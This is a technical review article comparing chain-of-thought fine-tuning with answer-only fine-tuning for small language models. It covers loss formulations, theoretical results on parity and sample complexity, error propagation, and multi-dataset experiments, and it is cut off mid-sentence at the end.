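# Fine-tuning small language models on reasoning or on answers alone: when chains of thought help and when they hurt

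## The two kinds of training target and what a fair comparison requires

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers adapt a model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of that job. When the job is to answer questions that have a definite answer, each example can pair the question with the answer alone or include a written chain of reasoning before the answer. A model trained on answers alone replies immediately, while one trained on reasoning first writes out steps, which influence its answer whether they are right or wrong.

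Fine-tuning on reasoning often teaches a model more about arithmetic than fine-tuning on answers alone, but researchers have also found tasks on which including the reasoning makes no difference or lowers accuracy. A model that writes out its reasoning is also slower and more expensive to run. The choice matters most for small models, since people usually fine-tune them to keep running costs low.

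### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict tokens across a large body of general text. Often the model is also instruction-tuned, so its developer has trained it further to follow requests. Each fine-tuning record contains a prompt and a target response. At each position in the target, the model assigns a probability to the correct token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it.

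During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the training example, even where it would have written something else. In use, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can carry through to the answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on chains of thought, calls this error accumulation.

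Developers commonly mask the prompt, which means the prompt remains in the model's input but the loss counts only the response tokens. Many also train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two much smaller matrices to each large weight matrix, so training updates far fewer parameters.

"Small" has no settled meaning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, note that small and large are relative concepts. Their student model was T5-base, with 220 million parameters, whereas Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, ran most of their experiments on a version of T5 with 11 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reserves "tiny" for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) covers 270 million to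 8 billion. Most current evidence concerns models of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, while much of the older work used students below 2 billion.

### One problem in four layouts

The word problem "A café bakes 3 trays of 8 muffins and sells 5 muffins. How many are left?" can become a training record in four ways.

| Layout | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | The problem | 19 |
| Reasoning-first | The problem | 3 trays of 8 muffins make 24 muffins. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. |
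| Answer-first | The problem | The answer is 19. 3 trays of 8 muffins make 24 muffins. 24 − 5 = 19. |
| Separate-task, first record | "Answer:" and the problem | 19 |
| Separate-task, second record | "Explain:" and the problem | 3 trays of 8 muffins make 24 muffins. 24 − 5 = 19. |

Chen and colleagues call the reasoning-first layout pre-thinking and the answer-first layout post-thinking, and find pre-thinking the most widely used. An answer-first model can stop as soon as it has given the answer, so the reasoning text affects training but doesn't have to be generated in use. The separate-task layout, which Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, has the same advantage because the developer can send only the answer prefix. However, its answers and explanations are less closely connected, since the model produces them in separate runs.

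Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the reasoning text and *a* for the answer, and let *N* be the number of records. With the prompt masked, the loss for answer-only targets is

$$L_{\text{answer-only}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\log p_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid x_i, a_{i,<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current weights. For reasoning-first targets, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the response as the reasoning followed by the answer and leave the loss otherwise unchanged. Splitting it at the point where the answer starts gives

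$$L_{\text{reasoning-first}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log p_\theta(r_{i,t}\mid x_i, r_{i,<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\log p_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid x_i, r_i, a_{i,<t})\right)$$

The answer term now depends on *r*, so nothing in this loss trains the model to go straight from the problem to the answer. In the muffin record, the final "19" is little more than a copy of the "19" one sentence earlier, so the arithmetic is in the reasoning tokens, many of which only carry the wording. Most of the terms in the sum also come from the reasoning. Researchers noticed this imbalance early, and some weight the explanation and the answer separately in the loss to correct it.

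### From human explanations to machine-written ones

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the labels in a large collection of sentence pairs, which mark whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design. A network that gave only the label got 84.01% of test pairs right, and one that gave the label and then an explanation did equally well, at 83.96%. When one network wrote an explanation first and another predicted the label from it, accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%. The label-predicting network scored 96.83% with human explanations, so the problem was the machine-written ones. It could not recover from a bad explanation because it had no access to the original sentences.

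In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the steps of a computation rather than an explanation. For 29 + 57, the target showed the column addition, including carries, and then the answer, 86. The baseline target was just 86. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained with the written steps learned to add, and kept some of the skill on sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained on bare answers failed completely on those longer sums. Nye and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, does a fixed amount of work before each token it writes. Written steps let it do more work on harder problems and refer back to intermediate results. But the steps did worse when the group trained a model of about 137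 billion parameters on only 374 programming tasks. Predicting a program's output directly succeeded on 10% of test tasks, while tracing the program line by line succeeded on 5%.

In the same year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, which researchers still use. It contains 8,500 grade-school math problems with human-written solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions and 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers alone. The gap probably overstates the benefit of full solutions a little, because a calculator filled in the arithmetic in them but could not help with bare answers.

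Human explanations are slow and expensive to collect. By 2022, very large models could write them through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to reason step by step or shows it examples. The same prompts did not work on small models, which Magister and colleagues note mostly produced illogical steps. Several groups therefore fine-tuned a small model, the student, on text written by a large one, the teacher.

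Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) use a typical recipe in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with "Let's think step by step", discarded every response whose final answer was wrong, and trained students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. As they point out, this filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer stays in the training data. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) describes a similar method, in which the student again writes both the reasoning and the label for each new question.

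### Why the early gains do not settle the matter

The headline numbers from this period are large. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 6.7-billion-parameter student of Ho and colleagues went from 5% with chain-of-thought prompting to 33% after fine-tuning on reasoning. But a comparison between a tuned student and an untuned one adds two effects together:

accuracy(reasoning-tuned) − accuracy(untuned) = [accuracy(answer-tuned) − accuracy(untuned)] + [accuracy(reasoning-tuned) − accuracy(answer-tuned)]

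Fine-tuning of any kind teaches a model the expected answer format, the style of the questions and, where it matters, the language. Comparing a reasoning-trained model with an untuned one therefore mixes these gains with any effect of the reasoning text. Isolating that effect requires a comparison with the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, judge that the overwhelming majority of the evidence for reasoning targets uses an untuned baseline. Such a baseline can be very misleading. In their own data, one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 44% after training on reasoning, but reached 49% after training on answers alone.

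The judgement is a little unfair to the founding papers. Ho and colleagues did train an answer-only student, and at 6.7 billion parameters it beat the reasoning-first student on 5 of their 12 tasks, including a commonsense quiz where it scored 76% against 57%. Magister and colleagues report a rise from 8.11% to 21.99% on GSM8K, but their baseline is unclear. They describe it in the text as a model fine-tuned on the original answers, but in a table caption as "without finetuning". They also used 6,725 training examples for the baseline and 5,337 for the reasoning, because they dropped the problems that the teacher got wrong.

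Another problem with an untuned baseline is that its answers may already contain reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, studied prompting without fine-tuning. They found that 16 of 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers did nothing to stop the model from writing out its working anyway. They then tested 29 open-weight models. Even when told to show no working under any circumstances, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on about a third of mathematics questions. Most of the long responses they sampled from answer-only requests contained real reasoning steps. This can greatly reduce the measured gain from chain-of-thought. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought improved one commercial model's score by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points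 over answers that the experimenters began for it and cut short.

Showing the models five solved questions with bare answers nearly eliminated the unrequested working, cutting the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Answer-only fine-tuning very likely suppresses it even more thoroughly. If an answer-tuned student scores below the model it started from, one possible cause is that the original was reasoning and the student no longer does.

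### What a matched comparison holds fixed

A matched comparison trains two copies of one student and changes only the target. In practice the experimenter has to control a good deal:

- Both copies start from the same checkpoint and train under the same settings, with equal effort spent on tuning them. *Punching Above Their Weight* uses one shared training configuration for this reason.
- Both train on the same questions. If the experimenter drops a question because the teacher's reasoning failed, it must go from both sets. Otherwise the reasoning set is smaller and probably easier. Showing the teacher the correct answer saves some of these questions: in the work of Magister and colleagues it raised the share of GSM8K problems that the teacher solved from 60% to 79%.
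- The answers come from the same source. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher respond to every prompt twice, with its reasoning mode on and then off, so that neither student had a better teacher. Their short condition is the teacher's ordinary reply, though, which can be longer than a bare answer.
- The loss covers the same part of the record. Ali and Hossain warn that masking the prompt in one condition and not in the other can reverse the apparent sign of the effect.
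- Prompts and templates match apart from the reasoning itself. *How Small Can You Go?* compares a "free-thinking" prompt with one that asks only for structured output, and concedes that the two differ in too many ways to credit chain-of-thought with the gain.
- The same decoding rule produces the responses and the same procedure extracts and scores the answers. The length limit is a necessary exception, since a reasoning-first model needs room to finish.
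- Both copies face the same test items, over more than one training run. When Ali and Hossain repeated one comparison with a second random seed, the gap between the conditions grew from 2 points to 11.

Even with all of these controls, a reasoning-first student writes more at test time, so changing the training target also changes the amount of computation used to answer. In the Bangla study, answer-only students averaged between 7 and 26 tokens per problem and reasoning-first students between 373 and 388. When the reasoning-first student is more accurate, the cause may be what it learned in training or the extra computation before the answer, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

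The answer-first and separate-task layouts offer one way to separate the effect of training on reasoning text from the effect of writing out reasoning before answering, since the student trains on the reasoning but still answers directly. Li and colleagues tested the separate-task layout against an answer-only baseline with the same settings, and both versions answered directly. With full training data, the best variants scored 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than the baseline on three question-answering sets. Some of that gain may be due to lucky selection, because the group tried nine weightings of the explanation loss, picked the best on development data, and reported scores on that same data for two of the three sets.

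Another way to make the comparison fair is to match compute instead of model size. Boizard and colleagues found that reasoning targets were 5 to 20 times as long as the same teacher's ordinary replies, so both training and use take more compute. If total compute is fixed, it may be fairer to compare a 3-billion-parameter student that reasons with a larger student that doesn't.

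## Theory: what written steps can teach and how they can mislead

Experiments on language models mix many causes together, so theorists study tasks simple enough to analyse completely. On some of these tasks, a model trained on written steps quickly learns a rule that it would never learn from answers alone. But the proofs assume that the steps are right and that the model can reproduce them. Either assumption may fail for a small language model, and the steps can then lower its accuracy.

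### Parity on eight bits

The standard example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if a secret set of positions holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The model receives strings with their answers and has to work out which positions count.

Suppose the strings have eight bits and the positions that count are 1, 4, 6 and 7. In the string 10110010, those positions hold 1, 1, 0 and 1. That makes three ones, so the answer is 1.

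A model that learns from answers alone might have three of the four positions right but use position 8 instead of 7. Its answer is correct exactly when bits 7 and 8 are equal, which is true of half of all strings, so it scores 50%, the same as a model with every position wrong. Neural networks learn through many small improvements, but here the score stays at 50% until the whole set is right. With eight bits there are only 70 sets of four positions to try, but with 64 bits and 32 secret positions there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

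A target with steps also gives the parities of smaller groups:

| Part of the target | Value for 10110010 | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | Bits 1 and 4 |
| Step 2 | 1 | Bits 6 and 7 |
| Answer | 1 | Steps 1 and 2 |

Each line depends on two earlier values. Only 28 pairs of bits could explain step 1, and a model that finds the right pair always gets that step right, even if it gets other steps wrong. The 64-bit problem becomes a chain of 31 such searches, and the largest, the last one, covers only 4,371 pairs.

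*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses an earlier bound on how much the gradient can vary with the secret set. Training uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it can teach the model about the secret set only if the gradient differs from one possible set to another. Computed over all strings, the gradient's variance across the possible sets is at most *F*²/*n*, where *F* limits the size of the model's own gradients and *n* is the number of sets. When *n* is 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the gradient is practically the same whichever set is correct, and a tiny numerical error can hide the difference.

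Learning by gradient fails even though the answers contain enough information to find the secret positions. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers them from roughly as many examples as there are bits.

### Theorems on learning with steps

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that intermediate steps can make such tasks learnable. The proof concerns a simple recurrent network that reads the input, writes the intermediate results and then writes the answer. The network is trained with teacher forcing, meaning that its input includes the correct earlier results, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

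The theorem requires that the number of sub-tasks grow at most polynomially with the size of the input, and that each sub-task depend on only a small, fixed number of earlier values. The network then reaches any chosen accuracy with a polynomial number of examples and weight updates. The second condition matters because the proof's bound on examples and updates grows exponentially with the number of values a step depends on. A partial parity depends on two values, while the bare answer depends on half the bits in the string.

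This applies widely, because any polynomial-time computation can be broken down into logic gates with a few inputs each. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some of these computations, no polynomial-time learner trained only on the answers can do better than chance. The negative result for parity is narrower. Wies and colleagues note that it holds for full gradient descent but not for stochastic gradient descent from a specially constructed starting point.

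They also trained an ordinary transformer, the size of the older language model BERT-base, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. On 32-bit strings, it learned easily with partial parities, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

Kim and Suzuki proved a sharper result for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than *d*² examples of *d* bits, a single weight update is enough to learn any parity. However, the proof assumes the network already contains a fixed component that computes the parity of two bits, so it only has to learn which two earlier positions to look at.

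Their experiment also separates two possible causes of a gain: learning from the steps and computing more before the answer. On 64-bit strings with 32 secret positions, one version of the network ran on its own output 31 times before answering, but its loss counted only the final answer, and it learned nothing despite the extra computation. A version whose loss counted every step, with teacher forcing, solved the task. Without teacher forcing, the loss on the steps fell but the answers never improved, because early mistakes made the later steps that depended on them wrong. With a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were reliable, this version solved the task too.

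### How many examples the steps save

Parity shows that steps can make a search feasible. Statistical learning theory is about how many training examples a learner needs, regardless of computation. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a fixed rule that adds one token to the text. The rule is applied *T* times in a row, and the last token is the answer. The learner knows a class of possible rules and has to find one that gives the right answers.

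They measure the flexibility of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Leaving out the terms for accuracy and confidence, the number of examples grows as

$$\text{answers only: } T\cdot \mathrm{VC} \qquad\qquad \text{answers and steps: } \mathrm{VC}\cdot\log T$$

The factor of *T* is unavoidable in the worst case. For a VC dimension of 10 and chains of 1,000 tokens, there is a class for which any learner with fewer than 5,000 answer-only examples will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the class contains a finite number of rules, however, the bound on the number of examples needed is the logarithm of the number of rules, with or without the steps, so this analysis shows no saving from including them.

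Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since removed the log *T*, showing that the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain when the steps are visible. With answers alone, that number can grow with the chain's length at practically any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Long reasoning therefore doesn't by itself make a task hard to learn from answers.

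Two later papers, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), study a stricter goal, where one wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as failure. Most uses of a small model don't require this, since only the answer is scored.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ask how much a particular kind of step is worth. Training has to rule out every candidate *h* whose answers are wrong too often. Each example does this with some probability, and steps raise that probability if bad candidates also get the steps wrong. The CoT information at error level ε measures this for the candidate that is hardest to rule out:

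$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h:\ \text{answer error}(h)>\varepsilon}\ -\log \Pr\left[h \text{ matches both the true steps and the true answer}\right]$$

For a finite class *H*, the learner then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ from

$$m=\frac{\log|H|+\log(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. To see what this means, imagine that every bad candidate gives wrong answers on just over 1% of questions but wrong steps on half of them. An answer-only example exposes it about one time in a hundred, and an example with steps every other time. The information per example rises from about 0.01 to 0.69, so the learner needs roughly one seventieth of the examples. If the steps have nothing to do with the answer, they save nothing.

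The information is never less than ε, so in this setting steps never hurt. That guarantee depends on the assumption, also made by Joshi and colleagues, that some rule in the class produces the training steps exactly. Altabaa and colleagues show that without this assumption, steps can be "harmful or distracting". In their example, one rule in the class gets every answer right, but no rule ever reproduces the steps. All candidates then fit the training text equally badly, so choosing the best fit is no better than choosing at random, whereas a learner that ignored the steps would succeed.

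This result is probably the most relevant one for small students, because a student of 1 billion parameters may have enough capacity to label a sentence correctly but too little to write the paragraph that a far larger teacher wrote about it. In experiments on small transformers trained from scratch, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found that written steps sped up learning but were not enough for more complex tasks, such as finding the items that two lists have in common. Early in training, the models often gave correct answers after skipping or contradicting the steps.

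### Dilution of the loss

Even when a student can reproduce the reasoning, most of the loss may have little to do with the answer. Suppose a target has 98 reasoning tokens and 2 answer tokens. If the loss is an average over tokens, the answer gets 2% of the weight.

A developer can instead average the two parts separately and then add them:

$$L = w_r\cdot\frac{1}{98}\sum_{\text{reasoning}}\ell_t \;+\; w_a\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{answer}}\ell_t$$

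where $\ell_t$ is the loss on one token. With both weights at one half, each answer token goes from 0.01 to 0.25 and each reasoning token drops to about 0.005. An answer token now counts 49 times as much as a reasoning token.

Counting tokens overstates the problem, however, because a small share of the tokens provides most of the training signal. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient at the model's output for the correct token as *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the model already assigns to that token. The gradient's size is therefore 0.01 for a token predicted at 0.99 and 0.70 for one predicted at 0.30. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that long reasoning traces contain many routine tokens with very low loss, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5". The tokens with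 high loss are mostly words that mark a turn in the argument.

Multiplying the answer's loss by 25 changes little when the answer only repeats the last step, as in the muffin problem, because that loss soon falls close to zero. Reweighting should matter more when the answer doesn't follow mechanically from the text before it, as with a class label after a paragraph of discussion. Reweighting doesn't teach the student to answer directly in either case.

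The measured gains are modest. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that read both images and text. They cite a dataset in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the response. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, and lowered the reasoning weight from 1.0 to 0.5 during training while keeping the answer weight at 1.0. Accuracy was 0.15 to 2.4 points higher than with the ordinary loss. Some of this gain may have come from the models finishing their answers more often, because the researchers also grouped the marker that ends the reasoning with the answer. In the case with the largest gain, the share of responses with no answer fell from 4.8% to 2.8%.

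Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, first trained models on the whole target, then continued with a loss on the answer tokens alone, keeping the reasoning in the input. Their score, which weights accuracy at 70% and correct formatting at 30%, rose from 0.767 to 0.844 for an 8-billion-parameter model but only from 0.418 to 0.428 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 0.439, when they used the answer-token loss from the start. Their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model are hard to use because three of the four methods have identical scores on two different datasets, and one average doesn't match the numbers behind it. Part of the gain may also come from the additional training in the second stage. Neither group trained a student on answers alone, so these experiments show how to improve reasoning-first training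 but not whether it works better than answer-only training.

### Errors that carry forward

A reasoning-first student has to write its own steps in use, and some will be wrong. Whether the steps are still worth having depends on four numbers:

- *q*, the chance that the reasoning it writes is sound
- *a*, its accuracy when the reasoning is sound
- *b*, its accuracy when the reasoning is unsound
- *d*, the accuracy of the same model trained on answers alone

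The reasoning-first student is right with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If *a* is greater than *b*, this exceeds *d* when

$$q > \frac{d-b}{a-b}$$

The table below uses *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.10. To connect *q* with length, each step is assumed to be correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong step is assumed to make the reasoning unsound. The figures are illustrations, not published results.

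| Answer-only accuracy *d* | Reasoning must be sound more often than | Longest chain that still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 39 steps |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 18 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 4 steps |

Even unreliable reasoning helps when answer-only training works badly, but reasoning has to be nearly perfect to help when answer-only training already works well. This could explain much of the difference in results between arithmetic, where small models rarely get the answer directly, and classification, where they often do.

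The threshold also depends on *b*. After a bad step, the student can still read the question and may ignore the mistake, and on a yes-or-no question even a guess is right about half the time. Raising *b* to 0.50 lowers the threshold for *d* = 0.90 from 0.91 to 0.83. The label network of Camburu and colleagues saw only the explanation, so it could not use the question to recover from a bad one. If *a* is no higher than *d*, even perfectly reliable steps lead to answers no better than the direct ones, and unreliable steps risk making them worse.

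Hard questions usually lower both *q* and *d*, so a single set of numbers for a whole test can be misleading. Estimating the four values separately for easy and hard questions is safer. Measuring *q* also requires checking the steps themselves, since a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, split the error in a related way. One part is the error that remains on the last step when all the earlier steps are correct. The other is the change in the answer when the model relies on its own earlier steps instead. They use 7 × 26 as an example:

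7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182.

The benefit is that each step is simple arithmetic that may have appeared in the model's training data, even if multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one did not. But if the model writes 7 × 2 = 16, it gets 160 + 42 = 202, which is the wrong answer even though the final addition is correct.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this second part can be arbitrarily large, even for a model that is very close to correct on every question, unless small changes in one step cause only limited changes in the next. When that condition holds, the error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially, depending on how much a change in one step alters the next. Wies and colleagues give a simpler limit for their networks, where the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error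 rates. With ten steps and a 2% error rate at each, that chance is at most 20%.

Shorter chains give errors fewer chances to spread, but each step has to cover more of the problem. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that the best length is intermediate and gets shorter as models become larger and more capable. Small students need small steps the most, but they are also the most likely to make a mistake in one of them.

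### When more reasoning data makes results worse

One might expect more reasoning data to reduce these errors steadily. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, describe a setting in which it first makes them worse. Each of their tasks is a linear regression: given *L* noisy examples, find the *D* weights that produced them. The teacher's reasoning is a run of gradient descent, which starts from zero and improves its estimate *s* over *K* steps:

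$$s_{k+1}=s_k-\frac{\eta}{L}X\left(X^\top s_k-y\right)$$

Here *X* and *y* hold the examples and η sets the step size. The student is a heavily simplified attention layer, which predicts the next estimate from the examples and the current estimate:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1}=s_k+\frac{1}{L}X\left(X^\top A\,s_k+\eta y\right)$$

The student learns one matrix, *A*, and reproduces gradient descent exactly when *A* is −η times the identity matrix. When used, it repeatedly applies its rule to its own estimates, for more steps than the teacher showed.

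The result depends on a training budget of reasoning steps. With *M* training tasks, the budget is φ = *M*(*K* − 1)/*D*. The first step of each run doesn't count because the estimate is still zero, so *A* drops out of the equation. Write α = *L*/*D* for the length of the context, meaning the number of examples per unknown weight. For very large problems, the student recovers the correct update when

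$$\varphi>\max\{1,\,1/\alpha\}$$

Counting unknowns explains this. With *D* weights, the matrix has *D*² unknown entries. Each teacher step supplies *D* equations if the task has at least *D* examples, but only *L* if it has a smaller number, *L*. With 100 weights and 200 examples per task, the student needs more than 100 tasks with two-step runs, or more than 20 with six-step runs. With 50 examples per task, both numbers double. Longer reasoning can therefore replace additional tasks if its steps add new information.

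Below the threshold, the student's errors can grow in two ways. In error accumulation, each step adds the same small error and nothing corrects it, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps *t*, and the squared error grows as *t*². In error amplification, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor greater than 1. If every step also adds one unit of error, the total after 50 steps is 50 with accumulation and about 1,160 with amplification by a factor of 1.1.

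Short contexts, with α below 1, take the student through four stages as the budget rises:

| Training budget | Error over many steps |
|---|---|
| Very low | Grows as *t*² |
| Higher | Grows exponentially |
| Higher still, but below 1/α | Stays bounded |
| Above 1/α | Matches gradient descent |

With almost no reasoning data, the student adds nearly the same correction every time, regardless of its current estimate. With more data, it begins to use the estimate, but short contexts leave part of the rule undetermined, and what it learns can magnify its own mistakes. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without repeated numbers. Such lists are consistent with both sorting and removing duplicates before sorting, and only more varied data can distinguish the two rules. With long contexts, the exponential stage doesn't occur, and the student goes straight from *t*²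 growth to the correct update.

Training all the weights of a linear attention layer produced the same rise and fall in error, as did training with softmax attention, the kind that language models use. The boundary between the two kinds of growth was less distinct with softmax because the effect of an error changes from step to step.

Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that their theory may explain a pattern in real fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on 20,480 long mathematical traces. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first but ended above their starting level after eight passes through the data. The parallel is loose, since Ren and colleagues measured scores during training on one dataset, while Takanami and Pehlevan varied the amount of data and always trained the student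 to the optimum. Small models trained on only a few long traces show a drop more like the one in the theory.

Takanami and Pehlevan did not test a student trained on answers alone, so their results show how much reasoning data a student needs, but not whether answers alone would have worked better. Their setting is also far from language. The inputs are random numbers, every step applies the same linear rule, and the student keeps only its latest estimate. The failures appear when the student continues far beyond the length of its training examples, whereas a fine-tuned language model can reread everything it has written and learns from its targets when to stop.

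## Comparisons over many tasks: arithmetic gains and classification losses

If written steps help mainly where direct answers fail, reasoning targets should help a lot on arithmetic and little or not at all on tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning targets with answer-only targets on 18 datasets. Reasoning targets raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets and lowered it on 11 of the other 14. Later studies of classification also mostly find losses, but with exceptions that a simple split between arithmetic and classification doesn't explain.

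### One student on 18 datasets

The datasets fall into seven categories:

| Category | Datasets | What the student has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP, GSM8K | Solve a word problem |
| Common sense | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, CREAK | Answer a multiple-choice question or judge whether a claim is true |
| Sentiment and topic | CR, SST-2, TREC, AGNews | Label a review, a question or a news item |
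| Paraphrase | PAWS, QQP | Decide whether two sentences mean the same |
| Inference | CommitmentBank, ANLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another |
| Word sense | WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences |
| Coreference | Winogrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank |

For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues built 20,000 training records. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, with up to ten attempts per question, and they kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on the reasoning followed by the answer and another copy on the answer alone, with the same training settings. At test time they sampled ten responses to each question and took the most common answer as the model's final answer.

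On GSM8K, the reasoning-first student scored 50.9 points higher than the answer-only student. It also scored higher on both ARC sets of science-exam questions, with a larger gain on the harder set. On QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, it scored 9.2 points lower. Bad training text is unlikely to have caused losses like this one, because GPT-4o rated 360 of the explanations and marked only one as unhelpful, a rating that a human checker overruled.

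Poor training settings explain part of the QQP loss. Zhu and colleagues searched over learning rates and numbers of training passes on three datasets and compared the best models of each kind. The loss on QQP shrank to 4.7 points, while the gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9. On CR, a set of product reviews, the difference went from −0.2 to −0.6 points, both close to zero. The count of 11 losses includes drops this small, so it overstates how often reasoning did much harm.

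The arithmetic gains may also be somewhat inflated. Voting over ten chains probably helps the reasoning-first student more, because chains that go wrong can give different answers while the correct ones agree. GSM8K also has only about 8,500 problems, including test questions, so 20,000 records must repeat many of them. A reasoning-first student can learn from several different solutions to the same problem, whereas an answer-only student sees the same answer again. Neither effect is likely to explain a 50-point gap.

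Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with three other students: Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B. They also tried reasoning from two stronger teachers, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-70B. Training on reasoning still lowered accuracy on some tasks in every case. Using prompts from two other people to generate the reasoning didn't turn losses into gains, and neither did training on several datasets at once.

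All these models are old. The paper came out in May 2025, but Zhu dates the original work to January 2024. Small models released since then have usually been trained on far more worked solutions before fine-tuning, which could raise the scores of both kinds of student. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would gain or lose.

### Predicting the gain from difficulty

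Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning helps in proportion to a task's difficulty, and they try three ways of measuring difficulty. The first is the average length of the reasoning that GPT-3.5 writes for the task. The second is the length of the reasoning that LLaMA-2 writes before any fine-tuning, when its prompt contains worked examples from three unrelated tasks. The third is the accuracy of the answer-only student, where lower accuracy indicates a harder task.

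The length of GPT-3.5's reasoning has a correlation of 0.00 with the gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had already trained on questions like those in GSM8K, which would distort the length of its solutions. The length of LLaMA-2's reasoning has a correlation of 0.71 with the gain, and answer-only accuracy has the highest correlation, at 0.93.

They turn the last relationship into a formula that a developer could use before paying for reasoning data. As printed, it is

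$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc} = 0.8031\times \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{answer-only}} + 0.6730$$

where ΔAcc is the change in accuracy from adding reasoning. This can't be right. For a task on which the answer-only student already scores 90%, it predicts a gain of 140 points. It also says that easy tasks gain the most, which contradicts the paper's own argument. In the matching figure, accuracy runs from high to low along the horizontal axis and the gains rise from left to right, so the slope should be negative:

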